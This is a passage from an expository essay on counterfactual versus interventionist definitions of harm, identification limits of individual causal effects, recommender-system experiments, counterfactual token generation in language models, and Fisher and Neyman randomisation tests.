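A more serious limitation is that the harm-averse agent already has the correct causal model. In the hospital, data on treatments and outcomes look the same before and after the swap. A harm-averse agent that had to learn from these data alone would make the same mistake as the other system. To do better, it would need evidence about how the treatments work, such as autopsy results.

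### Choosing a dose

Exact ties may be rare, but an agent can also accept a lot of harm for a tiny gain. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia. They used a published model, based on randomised trials, that predicts how much a daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms. The default dose was zero.

The average effect was greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With a harm aversion of 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Halving the expected harm by lowering the dose reduced the average effect by only 0.2%, and cutting the harm by 90% reduced the average effect by 2%. As the dose approaches 19.3 mg, each extra milligram adds little to the average effect but still makes some patients worse off.

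These percentages do not show how much harm there was to begin with. They also depend on the model's assumption that the random noise in a patient's symptoms would have been the same at every dose, which a trial that gives each patient one dose cannot check.

A penalty for variance also led to lower doses, because patients' results varied more at higher doses. But if untreated patients varied widely and the drug made their symptoms steadier, the same penalty would lead to a dose that does more harm and has a smaller average effect than the dose that maximises the average effect.

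### Counting only expected results

*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) contrasts counterfactual harm with *interventionist harm*. A treatment does interventionist harm if people who share the same known features have worse expected results with it than without it. When the outcome is death, this means that for some group with features x,

P(death if treated | x) − P(death if untreated | x) > 0.

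This definition averages outcomes within each group and doesn't compare the outcomes the same patient would have with and without treatment. The mild and drastic treatments both lower the risk of death from 0.5 to 0.2, so neither causes interventionist harm.

The main argument for this approach is that it saves more lives. Suppose researchers improve the drastic treatment so that it cures 85% of patients and kills 15%. If it is still equally likely to kill either kind of patient, its expected harm is 0.075. An agent with a harm aversion of 1 scores it at 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775 and still chooses the mild treatment, which scores 0.8, so five more patients in every hundred die than with the drastic treatment. According to *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, this happens in general when policies rely on counterfactual harm and the outcome is death.

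The patients have reason to object. If they know no more than their doctor and mainly want to live, each would choose an 85% chance of recovery over an 80% chance.

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply that giving harm extra weight is reasonable in some decisions and absurd in others. They return to Gelman and Mikhaeil's example of two guns, in which switching to the safer gun saves 6 of every 42 players and kills 5 others if the results are independent. Someone who gives each life saved half the weight of each death would keep the more dangerous gun, because ½ × 6 is less than 5, and that choice seems absurd.

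Koch and colleagues then apply the same numbers to a judge who can release a defendant or demand cash bail. Bail prevents 6 defendants in 42 from being arrested again but causes 5 in 42 to be arrested again. A judge might reasonably put more weight on the harm the state causes by coercion than on the arrests that bail prevents.

The bail example is a weak argument for using counterfactuals. A judge who counts bail itself as a harm would also release the defendant if that harm outweighed the net 1 arrest in 42 that bail prevents, and would not need to know who would have been arrested otherwise.

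### The dispute over personalised decisions

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that patients have reason to care about individual effects even when average effects are the same. They compare two drugs that relieve pain, one that affects no one's survival and one that saves 10% of patients but kills another 10%. They expect everyone to accept the first drug, but only the most desperate to accept the second. But if 10% of patients would die untreated, 10% would also die with either drug. A patient who cares only about pain and the chance of survival therefore has no reason to prefer the first.

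In Mueller and Pearl's main example, 49% of men survive a deadly disease when a trial assigns them a drug, compared with 21% when it does not. The results for women are almost identical. They then add a survey of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Among the men, 70% took it, and the survival rate was 70% both for those who took it and for those who did not.

Men who took the drug by choice and survived therefore make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. The same share survives when everyone has to take the drug, so none of the men who would have avoided it can survive on it. Without the drug, 70% of the men who would avoid it survive. These survivors make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men, and the drug would kill them. They are also the only men who survive when nobody takes it, so the drug must save all 49% who chose it and survived.

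The survey results for women, by contrast, imply that the drug saves 28% of them and kills none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that women should take the drug without hesitation but that men have serious cause for concern.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". They argue that a doctor who knows only that the patient is a man should give him the drug, because 49% of men then survive. A rule that gives harm three times the weight of benefit would withhold it, because the drug would kill 21 of every 100 men and save 49, and 3 × 21 is more than 49. Only those 21 men would survive without the drug, and the 49 it would have saved would die.

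Dawid and Senn also doubt that a patient's outcome under the treatment they didn't receive exists, unless the universe is fully deterministic. They find it implausible that people in a trial and people in a survey are alike enough to combine their figures. In one large trial of arthritis drugs, two groups of centres followed nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed at the start, and results for the same drug differed between the two groups.

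A doctor can do better than both rules by asking each man whether he would choose the drug and giving it only to those who would. Under this policy, 70% of men survive. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, use this to argue that detecting the harm does not require counterfactuals. The drug lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would choose it and raises the rate by 70 points among men who would avoid it. The increase is interventionist harm because a doctor can record a man's preference.

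They also prove a general result for cases where researchers can properly combine a trial with a survey. The data then establish that some counterfactual harm occurs if and only if they establish interventionist harm to people who would choose the treatment or to people who would avoid it.

This result is about detecting harm, so it doesn't settle what a doctor should do when the patient can't be asked, for example because they are unconscious. It also doesn't cover harm that the data neither establish nor rule out. Recovery rates alone cannot establish that the drastic treatment harms anyone, so a doctor who avoids it because it might harm some patients has to rely on other knowledge of how it works.

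### Going round in circles with tuberculosis

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, describe three options for which a rule based on the number of people harmed goes round in a circle. The patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill. There are six possible outcomes, from worst to best:

1. death within a year;
2. tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics;
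3. tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics;
4. latent tuberculosis;
5. a cure with side effects;
6. a cure without side effects.

Without treatment, one patient in six dies and the rest still have latent tuberculosis. With strong antibiotics, half the patients get outcome 2 and half get outcome 5. With weak antibiotics, five in six get outcome 3 and one in six gets outcome 6.

Trials cannot show which outcomes under different options belong to the same patient. The table gives one possible matching for six patients, in which healthier patients do at least as well as sicker ones under every option.

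| Number of patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a rule recommends a switch whenever at least as many patients gain as lose. Among six patients, switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics helps four and harms two. The counts are the same for switching from strong to weak antibiotics, and from weak antibiotics back to no treatment. The rule approves all three switches, but together they leave all six patients where they started.

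The circle does not depend on this particular table. Strong antibiotics are worse than no treatment only for patients who get outcome 2, at most half of the total. Weak antibiotics are worse than strong ones only for patients whom the strong ones would have cured, again at most half. Five patients in six have outcome 4 without treatment, and five in six have outcome 3 with weak antibiotics. At least two thirds of patients must therefore be in both groups, and they all do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics.

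The interventionist approach avoids the circle by giving each option a single expected utility, though someone still has to choose the value of each outcome. If the six outcomes are worth 1 to 6 points, all three options average 3.5, so there is no reason to switch. If they are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best, with an average of 6. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, no treatment is best, with an average of about 6.7.

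The circular rule treats all harms as equal, so developing side effects counts as much as dying. It also compares each option with a different baseline. Sawant and Stensrud criticise a definition of harm and list Richens and colleagues among those who use it, but Richens and colleagues weight each harm by the utility lost. The rule used by Richens and colleagues can't lead in a circle, even if the default moves to the current treatment at every step. It allows a switch only if expected utility rises by more than the penalty for harm, and expected utility can't keep rising around a circle. With values of 1 to 6, it would allow none of the three switches.

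Koch and colleagues defend even the rule that counts all harms equally. In their view, choosing strong antibiotics over no treatment is a different option from choosing them over weak antibiotics, because the patient misses out on something different. They prove that preferences based on expected utility are consistent and never circular if they cover all of a patient's potential outcomes, not just the actual one.

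Sawant and Stensrud compare treatments only by the results each one produces, and Koch and colleagues reject that premise. If a doctor considers all three options at once and uses one fixed utility function, the preferences don't form a circle, although the ranking of two treatments can depend on what the third one is. This defence shows that the preferences are logically consistent, but it does little to reassure a patient whose doctor gives her two courses of antibiotics and then says she should have had neither.

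### Harm compared with what?

The default action never does harm by this definition, because replaying a case with the same action gives the same result. The choice of default can therefore change which of two options counts as more harmful. The table shows the expected harm of each option in the earlier example, assuming the effect of the drastic treatment is independent of how the patient would fare under the other two options.

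| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of the mild treatment | Harm of the drastic treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mild treatment | 0.3 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Drastic treatment | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |

If the drastic treatment is already standard, it counts as harmless, and the mild treatment harms the 16% of patients who would have survived only with the drastic one. Both treatments still have a recovery rate of 80%.

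Richens and colleagues treat the choice of default action as part of the question, just as the choice of control group is part of a trial's question. People's duties often suggest which default to use. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she normally hasn't harmed him, because she never owed him a gift. But if she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand over the clubs, and keeping them harms him. Similarly, a passer-by who doesn't treat a dying patient merely fails to help, but a doctor whose guidelines require the mild treatment does harm by withholding it, since 60% of the patients who die untreated would have recovered with it.

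These verdicts are sensible, but the definition doesn't explain the duties behind them, and duties don't always determine the default. If a doctor follows guidelines that require the drastic treatment and the patient dies of an allergic reaction, Richens and colleagues still use no treatment as the default, because the question is whether the treatment itself was harmful.

Even a clear default may not be enough to determine whether an action did harm. Suppose a thief steals $1 from Bob, which alerts him and stops a second thief from taking $2. The theft leaves Bob $1 better off than if the first thief had done nothing. To count it as harm, Richens and colleagues assume that the second thief would have stayed away anyway. But if someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture, Richens and colleagues compare the shooting with what the torturer would have done, and conclude that it did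 no harm. The causal models of the two cases are identical, so someone has to judge which comparison matters.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern propose a definition with a default level of utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes them to fall below that level when another action could have led to something better. Richens and colleagues object with the case of an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter shoots the soldier because there is no rescue attempt, and another would have shot him if there had been one. The soldier would have died either way, yet the officer harmed him under the default-utility definition, because it allows a comparison with a rescue in which the second sharpshooter holds fire.

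An AI company has to make the same choice of default when it tests whether its recommender harms users. It could compare the recommender with a chronological feed or with no feed. If it uses the current recommender as the default, it will find no harm, whatever the recommender does.

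## Can data show which individuals were affected?

Once a company has decided what to compare its recommender with, it can run an experiment in which it switches the recommender on for a random half of its users and off for the rest, then asks everyone whether they agree with some proposal. With enough users, this gives the share who agree under each condition almost exactly. But each user answers under only one condition, so the experiment does not show how the same user would have answered under the other. Adding more users would make the estimates of the two shares more precise, but it would not supply these missing answers.

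### Seeing, doing and imagining

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) divides causal questions into three levels. Questions of *association* concern what tends to occur together, questions of *intervention* concern what would happen if someone acted, and *counterfactual* questions concern what would have happened in a case where something else actually happened.

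One of their models has a drug that keeps a patient alive only if the patient has a natural resistance to the disease, as a quarter of patients do. Doctors mostly prescribe it to people with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have. The three levels then give very different impressions of the drug:

- Association: 74% of patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't.
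- Intervention: 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% if nobody did.
- Counterfactual: of the patients who went without it and died, about 2% would have survived with it.

A second example resembles the recommender experiment. Half of all patients recover with a treatment, and half recover without it. In one model, the treatment makes no difference to anyone. In another, it saves every patient who would have died without it and kills every patient who would have recovered. Both models produce the same medical records and experimental results. But if a patient took the treatment and died, the first model implies that he would have died anyway, and the second implies that he would certainly have lived without it.

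Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are normal. If someone drew a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability that all the facts at one level would answer every question at the next would be zero. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion using a topological definition of "almost never". There are exceptions, such as when everyone who takes a treatment recovers and nobody else does, which makes its effect on each patient obvious.

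Some counterfactual questions can still be answered under the theorem. In the drug example, 29% of patients take the drug and 74% of those survive, so 21.5% of all patients take it and survive. If everyone took it, 25% would survive. The other 3.5% must be among the 71% who did not take it, so about 5% of that group would have survived with the drug. This calculation needs only records and an experiment because it never combines two outcomes of the same patient.

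The criteria from earlier sections fall on different levels:

| Criterion | Level | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | association | decisions in each group as it is |
| Zero average effect over everyone | intervention | mean outcomes under two actions |
| Unriggable process | intervention | expected reward functions under different policies |
| No influence (Carroll and colleagues) | intervention | distributions of a person's states under a policy and under inaction |
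| Interventionist harm | intervention | expected outcomes within a group |
| No response incentive, no impact incentive | counterfactual | one setting, replayed with a change |
| No instrumental control incentive, path-specific objective | counterfactual | utility after one action, with a variable as it would be after another |
| Counterfactual fairness, counterfactual harm | counterfactual | an actual person's result and the one they would otherwise have had |

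An average criterion can therefore be counterfactual. An instrumental control incentive is a difference between two expectations, but one of them combines the results of two different actions. Uninfluenceability is also counterfactual. In the family example, it depends on what the other parent would have said, which is why every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that behaves identically.

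### How many people changed?

Although an experiment doesn't reveal the pairing, it limits what the pairing can be. Let p₀ be the share of users who agree without the recommender, p₁ the share who agree with it, and q the unknown share who would agree without it but disagree with it. The other shares follow by subtraction:

| Without → with the recommender | Share of users |
|---|---|
| agree → agree | p₀ − q |
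| agree → disagree | q |
| disagree → agree | p₁ − p₀ + q |
| disagree → disagree | 1 − p₁ − q |

No share can be negative, so

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ q ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

If the share of users who agree is 50% both with and without the recommender, then q, the share who move away from agreement, can be anything from 0 to 50%. An equal share must move towards agreement, so the recommender may have changed nobody's answer or everybody's. If 50% agree without the recommender and 60% agree with it, q lies between 0 and 40%. The share who move towards agreement is 10 points larger than q, so between 10% and 90% of users changed their answer in total.

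*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) derives limits of this kind and proves that experimental results alone cannot narrow them. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) applies them to the tests that online platforms run before changing a product. It shows that the share of people a change makes worse off can be determined exactly only if everyone in each recorded group would have the same outcome under at least one of the two versions of the product.

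Recorded traits can narrow the range of q because the limits apply within each group. Suppose half the users are young and half old. Agreement rises from 10% to 40% among the young and falls from 90% to 80% among the old, so overall it still rises from 50% to 60%. At most 10% of the young can have moved away from agreement, and between 10% and 20% of the old must have. Overall, q is therefore between 5% and 15%, whereas without the group figures it could have been as high as 40%.

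The most useful trait to record may be the answer each user gave before the experiment. Suppose that 5% of users without the recommender change their answer during the experiment, and 30% of users with it do. At most 5% of users would have changed their answer anyway, so the recommender altered the final answer of at least 25%. It altered the final answer of at most 35%, because up to 5% may have kept an answer they would have changed without it. Of the users who changed their answer with the recommender, at least five in six would not have done so without it, although this does not prove that it changed any particular user's mind.

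Kallus also considers a platform that gives each recorded group the version with the better average result for that group. Some people may do worse under this policy than they would have with the other version, but the platform's data can never establish that anyone did. For instance, if young users do better on average with the new version, it is always possible that none of them does worse with it.

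### Path-specific effects over several steps

Path-specific objectives, which ignore any gain an agent makes through a protected variable, face a harder version of this problem. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) uses the AIDS drug AZT as an example. In the paper's model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. A researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients received the same antibiotics they would have received without AZT.

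Pneumonia affects survival directly and also determines who gets antibiotics. The researcher therefore needs to know each patient's pneumonia status with AZT, for its direct effect on survival, and without AZT, to determine the antibiotics. No experiment can show both for the same patient. Avin and colleagues call a variable in this position a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes their story. The same question about painkillers avoids this problem, because in the model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

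They prove that if the graph has a recanting witness, even the results of every possible experiment do not determine the path-specific effect. If there is none, experiments are enough, as long as no hidden factor influences two of the variables.

A recommender can have the same problem. Suppose a user who reads late comes to agree with a cause, and the next day she clicks on a post if she read late or agrees with the cause. The designer lets the agent earn clicks through late reading but not by changing opinions. To score a new post, the simulator has to combine whether she would read late after the new post with the opinion she would have after the usual one. It therefore counts a click if she would have read late after at least one of the two posts. The two worlds below, each with three equally common kinds of user, follow the functions in the proof by Avin and colleagues.

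| World | Kind of user | After the usual post | After the new post | Clicks in the path-specific calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | stops early | reads late | yes |
| A | 2 | reads late | stops early | yes |
| A | 3 | reads late | stops early | yes |
| B | 1 | reads late | reads late | yes |
| B | 2 | reads late | stops early | yes |
| B | 3 | stops early | stops early | no |

In both worlds, two thirds of users read late after the usual post and one third do after the new one. Even an experimenter who could set people's reading time and opinions would get the same results in both worlds, because each user still sees only one post. But the new post has a path-specific score of 1 in world A and ⅔ in world B. The usual post scores ⅔ in both, so the agent should prefer the new post in world A and be indifferent in world B.

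Farquhar and colleagues note that in their general model this happens whenever the agent's action has effects beyond a single time step. The unprotected part of the world then influences both the reward and the later state of the protected part.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) instead redefines effects along a path so that researchers could test claims about them in a future trial, without combining incompatible histories. The new definitions are closely tied to the old ones except where there is a recanting witness, so they don't provide the score that a designer wants here.

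### What the helpful assumptions cost

According to Pearl's note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, counterfactual statements can be computed only from a model of the underlying functions or from known properties of those functions. Each of the common assumptions supplies such a property.

The simplest assumption is that effects never reverse direction, which is called *monotonicity*. If the recommender never moves anyone away from agreement, q is zero. Tian and Pearl show that the share who changed then equals the average effect, which is 10% when agreement rises from 50% to 60%. If agreement stays at 50%, nobody changed, so the average criterion gives the same protection as the individual one. But monotonicity can't settle the worry that opposite effects cancel, because it assumes there are no opposite effects. The assumption is also doubtful for persuasion, since some people may harden their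 views when a chatbot disagrees with them.

Monotonicity, the assumption that a drug never kills anyone who would have lived without it, is at least partly testable. If this holds, the survival rate when people choose for themselves must lie between the rates when nobody takes the drug and when everyone does. The drug fails this test for the men in Mueller and Pearl's example, because 70% of them survive when they choose and only 49% when they all take it. Passing the test would not prove that a drug kills nobody.

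*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) makes a weaker assumption and gets a weaker result. It narrows the limits by assuming a range for the correlation between a person's two potential outcomes. In the experiment with 50% and 60%, suppose the correlation is not negative, so that people who agree without the recommender are at least as likely as others to agree with it. Then at least 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of users agree either way, and the recommender moves at most 20% away from agreement, instead of 40%. The assumption seems reasonable for most opinions, but it would fail for a recommender that reliably provokes people into the opposite view. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the limits by using the parts of the causal graph that are known.

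A designer may also know the form of the functions. Avin and colleagues mention that path-specific effects can be identifiable in linear models despite a recanting witness. In the late-reading example, suppose users clicked once for reading late and once more for agreeing with the cause. The new post's mean score would be ⅓ + ⅔ = 1 in both worlds, because the mean of a sum depends only on the two separate means. The mean for "late reading or agreement" also depends on how often both occur in the same person. To use the sum, the designer must be sure that it is correct even for a user who stopped early but has a late reader's opinions, and no such user exists without an experiment that sets opinions directly.

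Another option is to assume that a person's outcomes in the two hypothetical worlds are statistically independent. In the experiment with 50% and 60%, this makes q equal to 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. A further 30% move towards agreement, so half of all users change. The assumption is convenient but usually absurd, because it would imply that half of users had changed their answer even if the recommender did nothing and agreement stayed at 50%.

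Carey calls a question *cross-world* if it combines the results of conflicting actions, and reports the criticism that answering one requires assumptions no experiment could test, even in principle. Milder versions of these assumptions are common. For example, the favourable half of the theorem by Avin and colleagues, which covers graphs without a recanting witness, assumes that different variables have independent background factors, even when the variables' values come from different worlds.

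A trusted simulator avoids the problem because it can replay each setting under every action. Bareinboim and colleagues make the same point about sciences such as Newtonian physics, where researchers may know the mechanisms well enough to compute any counterfactual. Nobody knows the mechanisms of opinion change that well. Two simulators, one built like world A and one like world B, would both match all experiments on real users but give the agent different scores, and more data could not show which to trust.

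An inaccurate simulator matters less for an agent's incentives. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their methods for estimating the protected variable's natural value can be inaccurate, but that all of them still remove the incentive to control it, because the agent's action has no path to that variable in the model used for training. However, an inaccurate estimate makes the score less accurate and leaves the designer without any assurance about what happens to users.

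Designers can also infer each user's preferences from a long record of choices and predict how those preferences would have developed under another policy. Economists use repeated records of the same people similarly. *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data* (2020), which studies workers who lose their jobs, uses such records to derive much tighter limits on individual effects, and in theory the records could even determine the pairing exactly. The method requires an assumption about how a person's past outcomes relate to the unseen one. For a recommender, the designer must also assume that clicks reveal preferences. If the recommender was running during the whole period, the record doesn't show how the user's preferences develop without it.

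### Rerunning a machine

When the "individual" is a single decision by a computer program, however, an engineer can restore the program's earlier state, change one input and run it again. If the program involves no chance, the rerun shows directly what it would have decided with the changed input.

Language models usually do involve chance. They write one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. A neural network gives each possible next token a probability, and a *sampler* then draws one at random. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names blue as its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. The paper considers how the answer would have continued if the model had picked purple. If an engineer replaces the word and lets the model continue with fresh random draws, any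 difference in the rest of the answer may be due to the new draws. The sampler has to behave as it did the first time for the replay to be of the same case. Reusing the random seed is not enough, because the replay starts from an input of a different length.

Even with the same draws, the result depends on how the sampler turns them into tokens. Suppose a model that screens job applications answers only "yes" or "no", and says "yes" with probability 0.51 for one applicant name and 0.49 for another. The sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and gives the first option on its list if the number is below that option's probability.

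| How the sampler orders its list | First name | Second name | Share of draws for which the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" always comes first | "yes" below 0.51 | "yes" below 0.49 | 2% |
| the likelier answer comes first | "yes" below 0.51 | "no" below 0.51 | 100% |

Both samplers produce the same probabilities, so nobody could distinguish them using records of the model's answers. The second sampler works like the reversed lottery for school places. Chatzi and colleagues conclude that, unless someone specifies the random mechanism, nobody can determine which tokens the model would have chosen.

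Their own solution is a *Gumbel-Max* model. For each possible token t, it adds a random number u_t, drawn from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of the token's probability d_t. It then picks the token with the largest total:

token = argmax_t (log d_t + u_t).

This reproduces the model's probabilities. In a replay, the engineer keeps every u_t and changes only the probabilities. A token can then change only if another token has become more likely relative to it. If the model picked A when A had probability 0.6 and B had 0.4, it must pick A again when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. For the job applications, the answer changes in only 2% of draws.

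Chatzi and colleagues tested this method on two small open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, and also used it to look for demographic bias. It adds almost no overhead, because the program only has to store the state of its random number generator at each token. If nobody stored the random draws, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers draws that could have produced the text. Usually many different draws could have produced it, so the result is a range of possible alternatives.

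The stability of Gumbel-Max reflects a choice about what should count as the same case. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that these replays always make the original token more likely than it would be in a fresh run. This is sensible for a yes-or-no answer but less so in the middle of a paragraph, where the same word may mean something else after a different beginning. Some common shortcuts, such as sampling only from the most likely tokens, can break the stability.

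For a deployed system, there is a definite answer to what its sampler would have done. But a developer could raise the share of affected applicants from 2% to 100% by switching to another sampler with identical probabilities, without changing anything an applicant could observe. An individual criterion for sampled text therefore has to specify the sampler. Otherwise it should apply to the model's probabilities.

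A researcher cannot observe how a user would have responded if she had seen the other post instead. If the researcher shows it to her a week later, she has already read the first one, and no one can restore her earlier state of mind. An auditor with full access to a hiring model can rerun it to find out whether it would have rejected the same application under another name. But the auditor cannot find out by rerunning the model whether the applicant would have had the same school record if she had been of another race, because that depends on how her life would have gone.

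### Are individual effects facts at all?

Some statisticians think that data can't reveal individual effects because no such effects exist. Höltgen and Williamson trace this criticism to Philip Dawid, who objected in 1979 to giving a joint probability distribution to outcomes that can't occur together. In 2000 he called the counterfactual approach to causal inference "essentially metaphysical". On this view, the complete answer from the first experiment is that half of the users agree under each condition, and the range from 0 to 100% doesn't reflect ignorance about a hidden number.

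Höltgen and Williamson add an argument from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. When we say that a match would have lit if someone had struck it, we assume that it was dry and that there was oxygen. The claim's truth depends on these background conditions, which speakers rarely list. A claim about what a user would have thought without a recommender depends on many more, such as whether she would have read a newspaper or talked to her brother instead. Philosophers have tried to settle such questions by considering the most similar possible world, but they have no agreed measure of similarity.

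The sceptics also argue that decision-makers don't need individual effects. Someone choosing a policy for a population wants to know how outcomes would be distributed under each option, which a list of individual effects would not show. In *Causal models predict average outcomes, not individual effects*, Höltgen and Williamson object that the usual framework makes predictions nobody can verify.

According to their account, the main respondents to Dawid in 2000 did not deny the conceptual problems. Donald Rubin defended potential outcomes as useful. James Robins and Sander Greenland argued that difficult problems, such as trials in which patients don't take the treatment they were assigned, cannot be solved without counterfactuals or something logically equivalent. This is a good reason to keep potential outcomes as a tool, but it doesn't show that every part of the tool corresponds to something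 real.

Computer programs give stronger evidence that some of these questions have answers. If an engineer has stored a program's state and its random draws, she can check what it would have produced from another input. The answer can depend on which sampler the program uses. If people's thoughts also follow from their state and circumstances by some fixed mechanism, there is a fact about what the user would have thought, though nobody can check it. If chance plays a real part in what people think, there may only be a fact about the probabilities of what the user would have thought.

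The dispute affects what a definition may require more than what an experiment can show. A sceptic who rejects every statement about how many users the recommender changed can still accept much of the evidence. In the experiment that recorded earlier answers, suppose that half of all users agreed at the start and that, without the recommender, 5% of each group changed their answer. Suppose also that, with the recommender, 20% of all users moved towards agreement and 10% moved away. The recommender then lowered agreement from 95% to 80% among users who had agreed at the start, and raised it from 5% to 40% among those who had disagreed. These are ordinary average effects within two groups, and calculating them does not require pairing each user's hypothetical outcomes. They show that there was movement in both directions behind the overall rise of 10 points.

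## What can an experiment refute, and what can it support?

A real experiment has a limited number of users, so two groups will differ a little even if the recommender has no effect on them. Researchers need to judge whether a difference is too large to be due to chance.

If the recommender changes nobody's opinion, both groups are random samples of the same opinions. A difference between them that chance can't explain, whether in the mean, the spread or the share of extreme opinions, is evidence that the recommender changed someone's opinion. But no result can confirm that it changed nobody's, because it could cause people to swap opinions without changing the overall distribution.

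"No average effect" is easier to support, at least within a margin. Suppose a company decides in advance that an average effect smaller than 0.05 standard deviations would be harmless, and its experiment gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.02. The method used to calculate such intervals captures the true value in 95% of experiments. This result supports the claim that any average effect is harmless, because the whole interval is within the margin. A result that is merely "not statistically significant" is not enough, because a small experiment might have an interval from −0.5 to 0.5.

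### Fisher's test on eight users

Suppose a researcher picks four of eight users at random, switches the recommender on for them, and later asks all eight to rate a proposal from 0 to 10. The four with the recommender answer 5, 7, 8 and 9. The four without it answer 2, 3, 4 and 6. Fisher's randomisation test then has four steps:

1. Calculate the difference between the group means, which is 7.25 − 3.75 = 3.5.
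2. Assume that the recommender affected nobody. Each user would then have given the same answer in the other group, so all the missing potential outcomes are known.
3. List the 70 ways of picking four users out of eight, and calculate the difference that each would have produced.
4. Count the differences at least as far from zero as 3.5.

Only four of the 70 qualify:

| Answers of the users with the recommender | Difference between the means |
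|---|---|
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4 |
| 5, 7, 8, 9 (the actual result) | 3.5 |
| 2, 3, 4, 6 | −3.5 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | −4 |

If the hypothesis is true, the probability of a result at least this extreme (the p-value) is 4/70, or about 0.057. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the researcher can't reject the hypothesis of "no effect on anyone". The test relies only on the random assignment, so it is valid even for eight users. Ding quotes Donald Rubin's description of the test as a "stochastic proof by contradiction".

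### Ding's paradox

The hypothesis of no average effect doesn't tell the researcher what each user would have answered in the other group. Neyman instead worked out how much the difference between the means would vary from one random assignment to another. With N₁ users in one group and N₀ in the other, its variance is

S₁²/N₁ + S₀²/N₀ − S_τ²/N,

where S₁² and S₀² are the variances of the two potential outcomes over all N users, and S_τ² is the variance of the individual effects. Nobody can observe S_τ², so Neyman left out the last term. This makes the test cautious when effects vary between people.

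In the example, the sample variance is about 2.92 in each group, so the estimated standard error is √(2.92/4 + 2.92/4) ≈ 1.21. The difference of 3.5 is 2.9 times the standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.004 under a large-sample approximation, or about 0.03 with a common small-sample correction. The researcher can therefore reject "no average effect" but not "no effect on anyone", even though there can be no average effect unless someone was affected.

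Ding shows that this happens in many realistic experiments. When Fisher's test reshuffles the users, it treats the gap between the two groups as part of the ordinary variation between people. In the example, the standard error over the 70 reshuffles is 1.73 instead of 1.21, so the same difference looks less impressive. In large experiments, Fisher's variance exceeds Neyman's by approximately

(1/N₀ − 1/N₁)(S₁² − S₀²) + (average effect)²/N.

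When the groups are equal in size, only the second term remains, and it is positive whenever the average effect is nonzero. The first term can make the gap much larger if the bigger group has more varied outcomes.

Ding simulated both situations with 100 units and 1,000 random assignments each. The average effect was not zero in either.

| Result at the 5% level | Groups of 50 and 50 | 70 treated with varied outcomes, 30 untreated |
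|---|---|---|
| Both hypotheses rejected | 497 | 8 |
| Only "no average effect" rejected | 15 | 62 |
| Only "no effect on anyone" rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Neither rejected | 488 | 930 |

In the unequal groups, Fisher's test rejected a false hypothesis in only 0.8% of runs, less often than it is allowed to reject a true one. Ding also gives a textbook example in which 18 of 32 treated units and 5 of 21 untreated units had the outcome. The p-values were 0.004 for the average hypothesis and 0.026 for the stricter one, so a researcher using a 1% standard would encounter the paradox, rejecting the average hypothesis but not the stricter one.

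Failing to reject a hypothesis is not the same as accepting it, so there is no contradiction. Good evidence of an average effect is also good evidence that someone was affected, whatever Fisher's test finds. But it is unsafe to infer an average effect from a rejection by Fisher's test, because the test can reject more than 5% of the time when the average effect is zero if the smaller group has the more varied outcomes. The rejection is correct, because some units were affected, but a researcher who reports it as an average effect is wrong.

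### At least how many people changed?

Fisher's test can also give evidence about how many people an action affected. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) begins with the hypothesis that an action raised nobody's outcome, though it may have lowered some. Lowering some outcomes would tend to reduce the treated group's lead, so a large lead is at least as surprising under this hypothesis as under "no effect on anyone". A one-sided Fisher's test can therefore reject both hypotheses.

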